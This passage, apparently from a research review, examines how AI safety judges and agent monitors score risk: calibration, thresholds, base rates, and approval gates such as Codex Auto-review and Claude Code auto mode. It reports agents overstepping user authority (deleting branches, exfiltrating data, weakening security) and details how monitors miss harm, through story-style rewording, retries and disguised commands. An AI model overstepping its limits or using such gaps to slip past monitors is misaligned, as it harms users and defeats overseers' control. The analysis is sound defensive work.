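With these stricter rewrites, excess changes ranged from 1.1% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini to 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, while the larger GPT-5.6 Sol had none. Moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, at 9.1%. The two studies used different judges and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the much smaller effects suggest that some of the gap Zhang found came from slight differences in meaning.

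Yes-or-no verdicts are also a limited guide to risk scores, because they miss any shift that stays on one side of the threshold and can make a tiny shift across it look large. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) compared harm scores from 0 to 1 under two wordings of a judge's prompt and found that the scores were correlated. But scores can be correlated even if one wording makes the judge harsher, as Zhang's third wording seems to have done.

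Some evidence suggests that a more rigid rubric keeps scores steadier when its wording or order changes. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded the quality of texts using an original rubric, a paraphrase and a version with the criteria in reverse order. Scores stayed fairly stable when the researchers converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusted the distribution of scores, but shifted more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text. Operators who tidy up a monitor's prompt should probably recheck the threshold, as they would after a model update.

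### The same content in another style

The format of a case can also change while its substance stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. New human labels for the rewritten responses matched the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases, so a judge's verdicts should have stayed almost the same. Four specialised safety judges then labelled each version.

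| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | Harmful responses missed: as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so the rise of 24 percentage points for HarmBench's judge represents 12 responses, and WildGuard's rise represents five. Some of the change for HarmBench's judge was general leniency, because it also raised fewer false alarms about the stories, but its overall accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. Llama Guard instead raised more false alarms, up from 12% to 18%. With bullet points, each of the four judges got one or two more responses right.

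These were small models trained to classify chatbot responses, and a large general model might be less affected. A shell command also leaves less room for style than a paragraph of advice. If the effect carries over to monitors of agents, it is probably strongest when the monitor reads an agent's own account of its work instead of the raw log.

### Context that should change the score

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and ignore information that should change their verdicts. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges safety policies that differed from the usual ones. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, including a request for self-harm support services. On 779 requests in four languages, the judges changed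 about 5% of their verdicts on average, though following the new policies would have meant changing more than 15%.

Removing the ordinary policy from the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. Most of them were apparently applying a standard learned in training that happened to match the policy. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" but kept the same definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the original labels. This suggests that they could understand the new rules but that the word "unsafe" led them to keep applying the old ones.

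A developer may have deliberately trained a model not to call self-harm content safe. An operator still needs to know about this behavior, because a monitor could similarly disregard a company's rule about which files may leave its network.

Plain facts helped the judges more. On 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, short explanations of the unfamiliar terms raised F1 by 0.06 on average. Explanations taken from other requests did not noticeably lower F1, although individual verdicts could have changed in both directions and canceled out.

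Weng and colleagues found that judges responded much more to changes in the policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and 515 of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". The results may differ because a lenient policy only raises the amount of risk that counts as a violation, whereas Alloula and colleagues reversed rules that safety training reinforces.

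Judges in Weng and colleagues' tests responded much more strongly to real changes in policy than to cosmetic edits, although the paper argues that the two effects are about equal. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the judge most affected by equivalent rewrites, the lenient policy changed more than four times as many verdicts as those rewrites did. A more serious concern is whether the right verdicts changed. The researchers drew their main sample so that strict and lenient human labels differed in half the cases. If the 200 cases in this test kept that balance, about half the verdicts should have changed, so DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many (70.5%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few (32%).

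Complicated policies are even harder for models to apply. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, asked models to list every rule that a conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent of each other. Its success rate fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts.

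Getting the exact list right is hard because the policies averaged about 20 rules each. A model that judged each rule independently with 97% accuracy would get the whole list right only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). By the same calculation, 12.9% corresponds to about 90% accuracy per rule. But a gate can let a forbidden action through by misjudging only the rule that forbids it.

Weng and colleagues point out that a judge that ignored the policy entirely would pass any test that only rewords the policy. A monitor's stability under irrelevant edits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it responds to relevant ones. In this invented example, three monitors score the same database deletion, and the gate blocks any action scored 80 or above.

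| Prompt | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the database is a disposable test copy | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The policy gains a version number | 30 | 45 | 31 |
| The database is live and has no backup | 30 | 90 | 90 |

B is a safer choice than A, even though its score is less stable, because A would approve deleting the live database. An operator who tested only changes to the version number would rank A first, because A's score did not change.

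## Do the scores match what actually happens?

A monitor can score consistently, respond to the right facts and still be wrong about how often harm occurs. If a score is a probability, researchers can test it by collecting the actions that scored about 30% and counting how many caused harm. They have run this check on language models' forecasts about incomes, illnesses and cyberattacks. The models often ranked cases well but gave probabilities that were much too high or too low. Monitors of AI agents are much harder to check, because the outcomes of most actions they score are unknown.

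### Ten actions with known outcomes

In this invented example, a monitor gives ten actions a probability of causing harm, and the operator later learns what each one did.

| Stated probability | Actions | Harmful actions | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 0% | 10 points |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 25 points |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 40 points |

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. A perfectly calibrated monitor's curve follows the diagonal, where the two are equal. This monitor's curve lies below the diagonal everywhere, so the monitor overstates the risk at every level.

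The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.22

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm:

Brier score = Σ(*p* − *o*)² ÷ number of cases

The four actions at 10% contribute 4 × 0.1², or 0.04. The four at 50% contribute 4 × 0.5², or 1.00, and the two at 90% contribute 0.1² + 0.9², or 0.82. The total is 1.86, and dividing by the ten actions gives a Brier score of 0.186. Lower is better for both measures.

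Two of the ten actions were harmful, so a monitor that gave every action a 20% probability would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Both scores are better than the first monitor's, even though giving every action the same rating does nothing to separate harmful actions from safe ones. The first monitor has an 81% chance of ranking a harmful action above a safe one, counting ties as half. ECE doesn't measure this ability. Better ranking does improve the Brier score, but here the first monitor's exaggerated probabilities worsen its score by more than its ranking improves it.

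A monitor can also do well on both measures just because harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 causes harm, a monitor that always answers 0% has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.001. It therefore helps to compare a monitor's results with those of a constant guess. Small groups can make a good monitor look worse than it is. If a group contains only two actions, both rated 90%, the observed frequency can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so there will always be a gap, however good the monitor is.

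None of this works for a severity score, which rates how bad a failure would be rather than how likely it is. Suppose a monitor gives a risky database migration a severity of 9, and the migration succeeds, as 99% of such migrations do. Treating the 9 as a 90% probability of failure would count it as a large error, even though the rating may have been accurate. The score should instead be compared with the damage when a migration does fail, or with an expert's estimate of that damage. Checking severity scores against real outcomes therefore requires failures whose damage someone has graded.

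### Good rankings at the wrong level

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on US census records. In the main task, a model was given ten facts about a person and estimated the chance that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten facts aren't enough to be certain, so a good model has to give many intermediate probabilities, as a good monitor would for ambiguous actions.

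The researchers obtained the probabilities in two ways. In one, they offered the answers as options A and B and read off the model's probability for each letter. In the other, they asked the model to write a number between 0 and 1. With lettered options, GPT-4o mini had an 85% chance of ranking a high earner above a low earner, but its ECE was 0.24. When it wrote a number, its ECE fell to 0.05 and its chance of ranking the two correctly fell only slightly, to 83%.

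Getting the level wrong made GPT-4o mini's predictions less accurate. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.16 with written numbers and 0.24 with lettered options. Models that predicted a high income for everyone were right 37% of the time, so about 37% of people were high earners. Giving everyone a 37% chance would have scored 0.23, slightly better than GPT-4o mini did with lettered options.

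This is mildly encouraging for monitors that write a risk score, and less so for safety classifiers that use the probability of the word "unsafe". But writing a number reduced the expected calibration error of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, and increased that of the instruction-tuned Yi 34B from 0.19 to 0.22.

An overall figure can also hide errors about particular groups. Cruz and colleagues found that one version of Mixtral gave Black people scores 17 points lower than those it gave Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Similarly, a monitor could be well calibrated overall but still understate the risk of one type of action, such as deletions.

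Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, extended this work to 31 datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and transport. "Zero-shot" means the models saw no solved examples. Each dataset had one main outcome to predict, such as whether a flight would be late. The researchers created 285 more tasks by asking the models to predict other columns in the data.

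Across the datasets, GPT-4o-mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.71 and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B. The models' rankings were often useful, but their probabilities were typically off by around 20 points. On many datasets, the probabilities were too high or too low across the whole range, so the model had identified roughly who was at higher risk but misjudged how common the outcome was. This error would matter a lot for a monitor, because harm from agents is much rarer than most of the outcomes in these datasets.

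Ren and colleagues used lettered options throughout, so written numbers might have been better calibrated. All four models they tested are now old. The larger GPT-4o ranked cases better than the other three, with an average AUROC of 0.77.

Success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another, even within the same dataset. The dataset explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC. That share rose to 53% after the researchers adjusted for some outcomes being harder to predict by any method.

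The spread of a model's scores was a better clue to how well it could separate the cases. GPT-4o-mini's average AUROC was 0.72 over all 316 tasks but 0.84 on tasks where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. Near-identical scores were often a sign that the model couldn't separate the cases, although a batch of similar cases would also produce them.

### Forecasts that came within a few points

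*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports much more accurate estimates. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasoning, and can then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models playing roles such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst.

The researchers tested the panel's accuracy on three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at hacking and security tasks. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the missing rate. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents would have been off by 12 to 20 points. The test used a single round of estimates, so discussion between the experts can't explain this accuracy.

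Most of the estimates' accuracy came from the agents' names. When the researchers replaced the names of the agents and benchmarks with anonymous labels, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.30 on one benchmark and negative on the other two. Adding a description of the benchmark barely helped, but adding both the names and the descriptions raised the correlations to between 0.71 and 0.97. The models had apparently learned which agents were strong, and used this with the visible results to estimate the rates.

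If a panel guesses close to the average of the visible results, its guesses can correlate negatively with the hidden results, because hiding a strong agent lowers that average and hiding a weak one raises it. The negative correlations therefore probably don't mean that the models were actively misled.

The models in the census study had no such list of results to set the level. A monitor usually sees one unfamiliar action, also with no record of what happened after similar ones. It also has to forecast a single event, whereas Lorenz and Fritz asked about averages over at least 40 tasks, in which luck mostly cancels out. Putting the observed harm rates of similar past actions in a monitor's prompt might improve the level of its scores, but the monitor could rely on those rates too heavily.

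The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each panellist gave an estimate and a range of plausible values, and the true figure fell inside that range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Another of their tests shows that a model can easily confuse severity with expected loss. A briefing on ransomware gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The researchers wanted estimates of the payment when a victim does pay, but four of the five panellists in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the median from human experts. A monitor asked to score risk on an undefined 0–100 scale could make the same mistake, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

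### Correcting the level without changing the order

When a model ranks cases well but its scores are too high or too low, an operator with enough outcomes can replace each score with the rate of harm observed at that score. In the ten-action example, replacing 10%, 50% and 90% with the observed 0%, 25% and 50% would lower the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.125. The order of the actions stays the same, so the chance of ranking a harmful action above a safe one is still 81%. The improvement would probably be smaller on new actions, because the corrections are based on the same ten outcomes used to calculate the Brier score.

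*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made such a correction for a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on hospital records to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes within a year. Before the correction, the model predicted an average risk of 21.3% for 4,982 patients outside the training data, but only 6.0% of them developed the disease.

They used a method called Platt scaling, which works on log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), so that the result always stays between 0 and 1:

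corrected log-odds = *a* × original log-odds + *b*

Fitting the formula to known outcomes gave *a* = 1.0049 and *b* = −1.5693. Since *a* is almost 1, the correction divides every patient's odds by about 4.8. A prediction of 50% becomes 17%, and one of 80% becomes 46%. The average prediction falls to 6.0%. Because *a* is positive, the ranking of patients stays the same.

The corrected probabilities were also close to the actual rates within risk groups. Patients in the high-risk group had an average predicted risk of 11.5%, and 11.7% of them developed diabetes. In the low-risk group, the figures were 2.4% and 2.2%. This check was probably somewhat easy to pass, because the 4,982 patients seem to include those whose outcomes the researchers used to fit the correction.

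Rescaling brought the predicted probabilities in line with observed rates, but it couldn't make the model better at distinguishing patients who would develop diabetes from those who wouldn't. The model's AUROC was 0.737 and its final Brier score was 0.054. Giving every patient a 6% risk would score 0.056, so the model's individual predictions improved the Brier score by only about 4%. Nearly nine in ten patients in the high-risk group did not develop diabetes within the year.

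The threshold for high risk also had to change. Shueh and colleagues classed patients as high-risk if their corrected probability was at least 5.6%, equivalent to about 22% before the correction. The correction could fail on new data, for instance if diabetes became more common.

About 300 of the 4,982 patients developed diabetes. If one agent action in 1,000 causes harm, an operator would need outcomes for about 300,000 actions to observe 300 harmful ones.

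### When a model supplies the outcome

A safety system can look well calibrated when another model judges the outcomes. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to estimate, from the first few tokens of a chatbot's reply, how likely the full reply is to be unsafe. Software could then stop a dangerous reply early.

The researchers created the outcomes by having the chatbot continue the same opening 16 times. CalibEval, another model they trained, labelled each continuation safe or unsafe. If it labelled four of the 16 unsafe, the target probability was 25%. On one dataset with Qwen3-8B as the chatbot, ProbGuard had an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.169 for a method that asked a model to state its confidence.

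These targets are real frequencies, a firmer basis than most safety scores have. But they measure how many of the 16 continuations CalibEval flags, not whether anyone was harmed or protected. CalibEval also supplied the targets used to train ProbGuard. Part of ProbGuard's advantage comes from being trained on the exact task that the test measured, since most of the rival methods were built to judge text that already exists.

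The risk that a guard's scores are checked against can depend heavily on which judge labels the replies. Measured against one dataset's own labels, CalibEval caught 94.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones, while GPT-5 caught 99.6% and wrongly flagged 41.4%. If 10% of the continuations from some opening were really unsafe and those error rates applied, CalibEval would label about 15% of all the continuations unsafe and GPT-5 about 47%. A guard perfectly calibrated to either judge's labels would therefore overstate the actual risk.

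Other monitor studies depend on similar labels. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), language models labelled the point at which an agent's work became harmful, and other models wrote all the tool outputs, so no tool ran. The paper warns against treating its main results as proof that the monitors are ready to allow or block real traffic. One of the datasets in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses ratings of how well an attack on a chatbot succeeded. Apollo Research's reference scores for coding sessions also came from models.

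### Why blocked actions have no outcome

Comparing scores with real outcomes would settle many of these doubts, but a monitor that blocks actions prevents the most informative outcomes from happening. If it blocks an attempt to delete a database, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have destroyed anything important.

Suppose a gate blocks 20 of 1,000 actions, and four of the 980 it approves cause harm. The incident log would be the same no matter how many of the blocked actions would also have caused harm. If 15 would have, the gate caught 15 of 19 harmful actions, or 79%. If only one would have, it caught one of five, or 20%, and blocked 19 harmless actions.

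Studies of software changes have the same gap. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) covers outages that engineers traced to a change after it went live. A change that never goes live can't cause an outage, so such data can't show whether a warning about it was correct.

Interventions can also change the outcomes of approved actions. A warning might lead a developer to back up the data before a risky migration, and the migration then does no lasting damage. The warning was useful, but in the log it looks like a false alarm. A harmful request may also cause no harm even without the monitor, because the agent may refuse it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* found that monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful requests the agent was about to refuse.

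One solution is shadow mode, in which a model scores live cases but its scores don't affect what happens. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes plans to try this at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. Prime Video freezes all software changes during major live events, although only about 5% of past changes caused incidents. A shadow trial would show what happens to changes the model rates as risky, unless something else stops them.

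Shadow mode is harder to justify for an agent that might wipe a server. An operator could instead replay blocked actions on an isolated copy of the system, or let through a small random sample of those whose worst outcome is minor. If the gate released one in 20 of these, the analysis would count each released action as 20. The operator would still have no real outcomes for the most severe actions.

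### Severe flaws and exploited flaws

Computer security has public scores for both severity and likelihood, and a record of what attackers later did. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) points out that the two can disagree, because attackers may never use a severe flaw.

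Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared the scores for a security team that has time to examine only 5% of new flaws. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, then checked whether a US government catalogue of exploited flaws listed the flaw within the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Flaws in the comparison | Later listed as exploited | Found in the top 5% by CVSS | Found in the top 5% by EPSS |
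|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January–March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included about two of the 40 that were exploited. Severity was therefore a weak guide to exploitation that year, and EPSS, the likelihood score, was a much better one. EPSS still missed 24 of the 40, and 21 of those were on neither list. Severity did better than EPSS in 2026, but only 11 flaws were exploited, so the difference means little.

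Ties also affected the CVSS results. For 2025, the researchers filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list with flaws tied at 9.8, choosing among them by publication date. Other choices among the tied flaws would have found between three and nine of the 40, still well short of the 16 that EPSS found. For early 2026, the range was one to five, so the tie-breaking rule could determine which system found more.

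An earlier study, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to EPSS and concluded that it often fails to predict exploitation. The study examined 600 flaws in Microsoft products, 13 of which attackers had exploited. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of at least 7. EPSS gave nine of the 13 a probability below 10% and one a probability above 70%, and had not yet scored the other three.

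More than half of all 600 flaws scored at least 7 on CVSS, so the high scores of the exploited flaws are weaker evidence than they look. Exploited flaws can also have low predicted probabilities when the predictions are well calibrated. If 1,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers should exploit about 50 of them, all of which will have had a low probability. Testing calibration requires following every flaw given a 5% probability, including those that nobody attacked.

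Koscinski and colleagues also argue that all 13 flaws should have had CVSS scores above 9 because attackers were exploiting them. But attackers can exploit a flaw that does only moderate damage, so this argument treats severity as likelihood, which they warn against elsewhere in the paper.

Researchers in this field have tested language models as severity raters by comparing their ratings with people's ratings rather than with what happened. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared the CVSS components that six models assigned to more than 31,000 flaws with the published entries. GPT-5 matched 71.6% of the entries on the privileges an attacker needs, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 49.5%. On attack complexity, it matched 84.7%, barely above the 83.9% for the most common answer.

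The published entries aren't a firm standard. In an earlier experiment that Jafarikhah and colleagues cite, 68% of human raters changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same flaws again.

### Monitor scores and real incidents

No published study appears to compare an agent monitor's numeric risk scores with later incidents. The closest evidence comes from monitors that don't give numbers and from models that score code changes.

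Anthropic logs cases in which its own agents misbehaved, such as deleting branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. It has used real cases like these to test auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks actions. According to the blog gu-log (2026), the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

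Anthropic has since compared auto mode with users who approve actions themselves, using 1,053 paid testers and records of real sessions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode did at least as well on every measure. These comparisons test the decisions, so they can't show whether a score of 60 means more danger than a score of 40.

Meta has both numeric risk scores and records of real incidents, but they are for code changes. Its Diff Risk Score, which Meta (2025) describes as a fine-tuned Llama model, predicts how likely a change is to cause a serious fault in a live service. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) tested language models on past changes with known results. When each method could hold back the same share of changes, the language models caught 1.05 to 1.52 times as many serious faults as the simpler statistical model Meta was using.

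Meta's best-known result probably came from that simpler model. Mockus and Abreu report that in the winter of 2023, Meta replaced a general freeze on changes with a gate that held back only the riskiest 16%. Compared with the previous year, 42% more changes went live and outages fell by 52%, so there were about 66% fewer outages per change. Other improvements during the year could explain some of the fall.

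Meta's engineers trained their models on past faults, whereas a typical agent monitor is a general model with a prompt. They also published results on how many faults a gate catches, which depends on how well the models rank changes by risk. They didn't publish whether changes with a predicted risk of 5% caused a fault 5% of the time.

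## What do scoring errors do at the approval threshold?

An error in a risk score changes a gate's decision only if it moves the score across the approval threshold. So a monitor can be several points off on most actions and still make nearly all the same decisions as it would with accurate scores. Its wrong decisions are mostly on actions that score close to the threshold. Because harmful actions are rare, even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can raise many more false alarms than correct alarms.

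### Near the threshold and far from it

Suppose a gate blocks any action scored 80 or above, as the first Codex gate did, and a monitor's repeated scores for the same action follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 (its standard error of measurement). An action that averages 76 will score 80 or above about 21% of the time, because the threshold is 0.8 standard deviations above its average. If an update raises the monitor's scores by 4 points, the action's average becomes 80 and the gate blocks it half the time.

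| Average score before the update | Chance of a block before | Chance of a block after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.003% | 0.07% |
| 70 | 2% | 12% |
| 76 | 21% | 50% |
| 84 | 79% | 95% |
| 95 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The update hardly affects the action that averages 60. It more than doubles the chance of a block for the action that averages 76. If the action that averages 84 really is dangerous, the update makes the gate more accurate. Real monitors tend to give a few round scores, so their decisions would change in larger jumps than this smooth curve shows.

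Retries give scoring errors more chances to let an action through. Before the update, the gate approves the action at 84 on 21% of attempts. If the agent tries three times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.79³, or 51%. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that makes an error once tends to repeat it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a limit that stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

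False alarms accumulate in the same way. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 10 independent checks, and a 64% chance in 20. At auto mode's lower rate of 0.4%, the same calculation gives at least one false alarm in about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions.

### When harm is rare

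Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones would flag 90 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

*PreAct-Bench* gives the general formula. If π is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = π*d* ÷ [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*]

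The same monitor looks very different depending on how common harm is.

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The top row represents a benchmark in which half the cases are harmful, while a gate on ordinary traffic is probably closer to the bottom two rows. With 100 harmful actions, detecting all of them would only raise the share of correct flags from 8.3% to 9.1%. To make half the flags correct, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%.

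Because of this problem, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports how much harm a monitor detects when false alarms are limited to 10% of harmless sessions, instead of reporting F1. But at that limit, an operator with 99,900 harmless sessions would have 9,990 false alarms, far more than most teams could review.

Some monitors cannot meet even that budget. One gave the maximum score to about a quarter of harmless sessions, so any threshold that flags anything will flag at least those sessions.

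### Setting the threshold from costs

If a score is a probability of harm, the relative severity of the two mistakes determines the threshold, as in the earlier example of the destroyed database. If approving a harmful action is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, because approving and blocking have the same expected loss at that probability (1/11 × 10 = 10/11 × 1).

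The costs should change the threshold but not the probability. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep the two separate. Four models estimated the probability that a code patch would fail its tests, then accepted or rejected it. Half the patches failed. The prompt gave either equal costs and a 50% threshold or ten-to-one costs and a 9.1% threshold, and was otherwise identical.

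The stated probabilities differed by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average between the two prompts. Most of that was noise, since only 2.0 to 6.8 points remained after the researchers subtracted the differences between identical calls. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chance could explain what remained. The noise may be the bigger problem, because it implies that identical calls differed by roughly 10 points, which is more than the 9.1 points between zero and the approval threshold.

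When the prompt included the ten-to-one costs, all four models' decisions cost more than rejecting every patch would have, and GPT-5.5's cost 3.7 times as much. When software instead applied the 9.1% threshold to GPT-5.5's probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, that ratio fell to 1.08. However, the software accepted at most 2.25% of patches for any model and never did better than rejecting them all. The same threshold would probably approve far more in ordinary traffic, where harm is much rarer. Still, the results are a good reason to keep the costs and the threshold out of a monitor's prompt and apply them in software.

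### What OpenAI's test of Auto-review can show

In April 2026, OpenAI published an evaluation by Trębacz and colleagues of Auto-review, the Codex reviewer that replaced the numeric gate. On real traffic inside OpenAI, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions for which Codex had asked to leave its sandbox. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by transferring data or weakening security settings. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure how many the reviewer catches.

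The 99.1% figure mainly shows that Auto-review rarely interrupts people. OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the remaining 0.9% would be a false alarm rate only if those users were right to approve every request. A high approval rate also doesn't show that the approved actions were safe.

OpenAI also gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where Auto-review did not check them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Those seven denials could all be correct, or all be false alarms. If they were all correct and the reviewer catches 90.3% of harmful actions in real use, it probably approved about one harmful action. If it catches only half, it probably approved about seven.

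The detection rate depends on which cases the test includes. For prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text from an outside source to try to take control of the agent, Auto-review denied 99.3% of attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included other categories, such as deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. OpenAI says Auto-review mostly allowed the additional cases because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that the company's researchers often agreed with those ratings.

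Results for Claude Code's auto mode vary even more. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to unauthorised places. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks. It missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, partly because it doesn't check file edits inside a project. But even among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the different tasks.

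*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing approval systems and found a similar dependence on the test. Harm occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks on one benchmark, depending on the system, and in 35.3% to 94.1% on another. In the second benchmark's dangerous tasks, an ordinary-looking command ran a script or other tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each dangerous task was paired with a safe one that used the same command and a harmless tool. A monitor that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart, so no threshold can block one and reliably approve the other.

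Auto-review's 90.3% is therefore good evidence that it can recognise many overeager actions, but a poor estimate of the share it would catch in another company's traffic. The figure also comes from a reviewer that used GPT-5.4, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer version in the summer.

### Thresholds on new data

A threshold that meets its false alarm target on one set of cases can miss it badly on another. Gao tested activation monitors, which are classifiers run on a model's internal activity, including one that predicted whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction it had just read. The agent made up to ten attempts at each case, and Gao counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any harmless attempt.

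Gao used 100 cases to set a threshold that should have kept the false alarm rate below 10%. On 75 new cases, it produced 14 false alarms (18.67%). If the new cases had come from the same population, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been below 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. On two other datasets, the activation monitors stayed below the target, at 2.0% and 8.7%.

A fourth dataset, Gao, had only 23 harmless cases, too few to set a threshold at all. If an operator sets the threshold just above the highest score among *m* harmless cases, the chance that the real false alarm rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that chance to 5%, the operator needs 29 harmless cases for a 10% false alarm rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the sample, so a larger sample doesn't help if the agent's work changes.

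Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a larger failure in a guardrail meant to catch malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. The guardrail flags an agent's reply when it closely resembles text the agent has retrieved. Xiao chose thresholds that would flag at most three of 192 harmless replies, and they flagged none. On new harmless replies, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 written by GPT-6 Luna (7.81%) and 69 of 192 written by GPT-6.1 Sol (35.94%).

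The new replies used different request templates and source formats, and half of the requests asked the agent to quote or reuse text. In an earlier test that kept the same templates, the recalibrated guardrail raised no false alarms on new replies. The stricter threshold also caught only one of the 19 replies by GPT-6 Luna that successfully spread an instruction, whereas the original threshold had caught 11.

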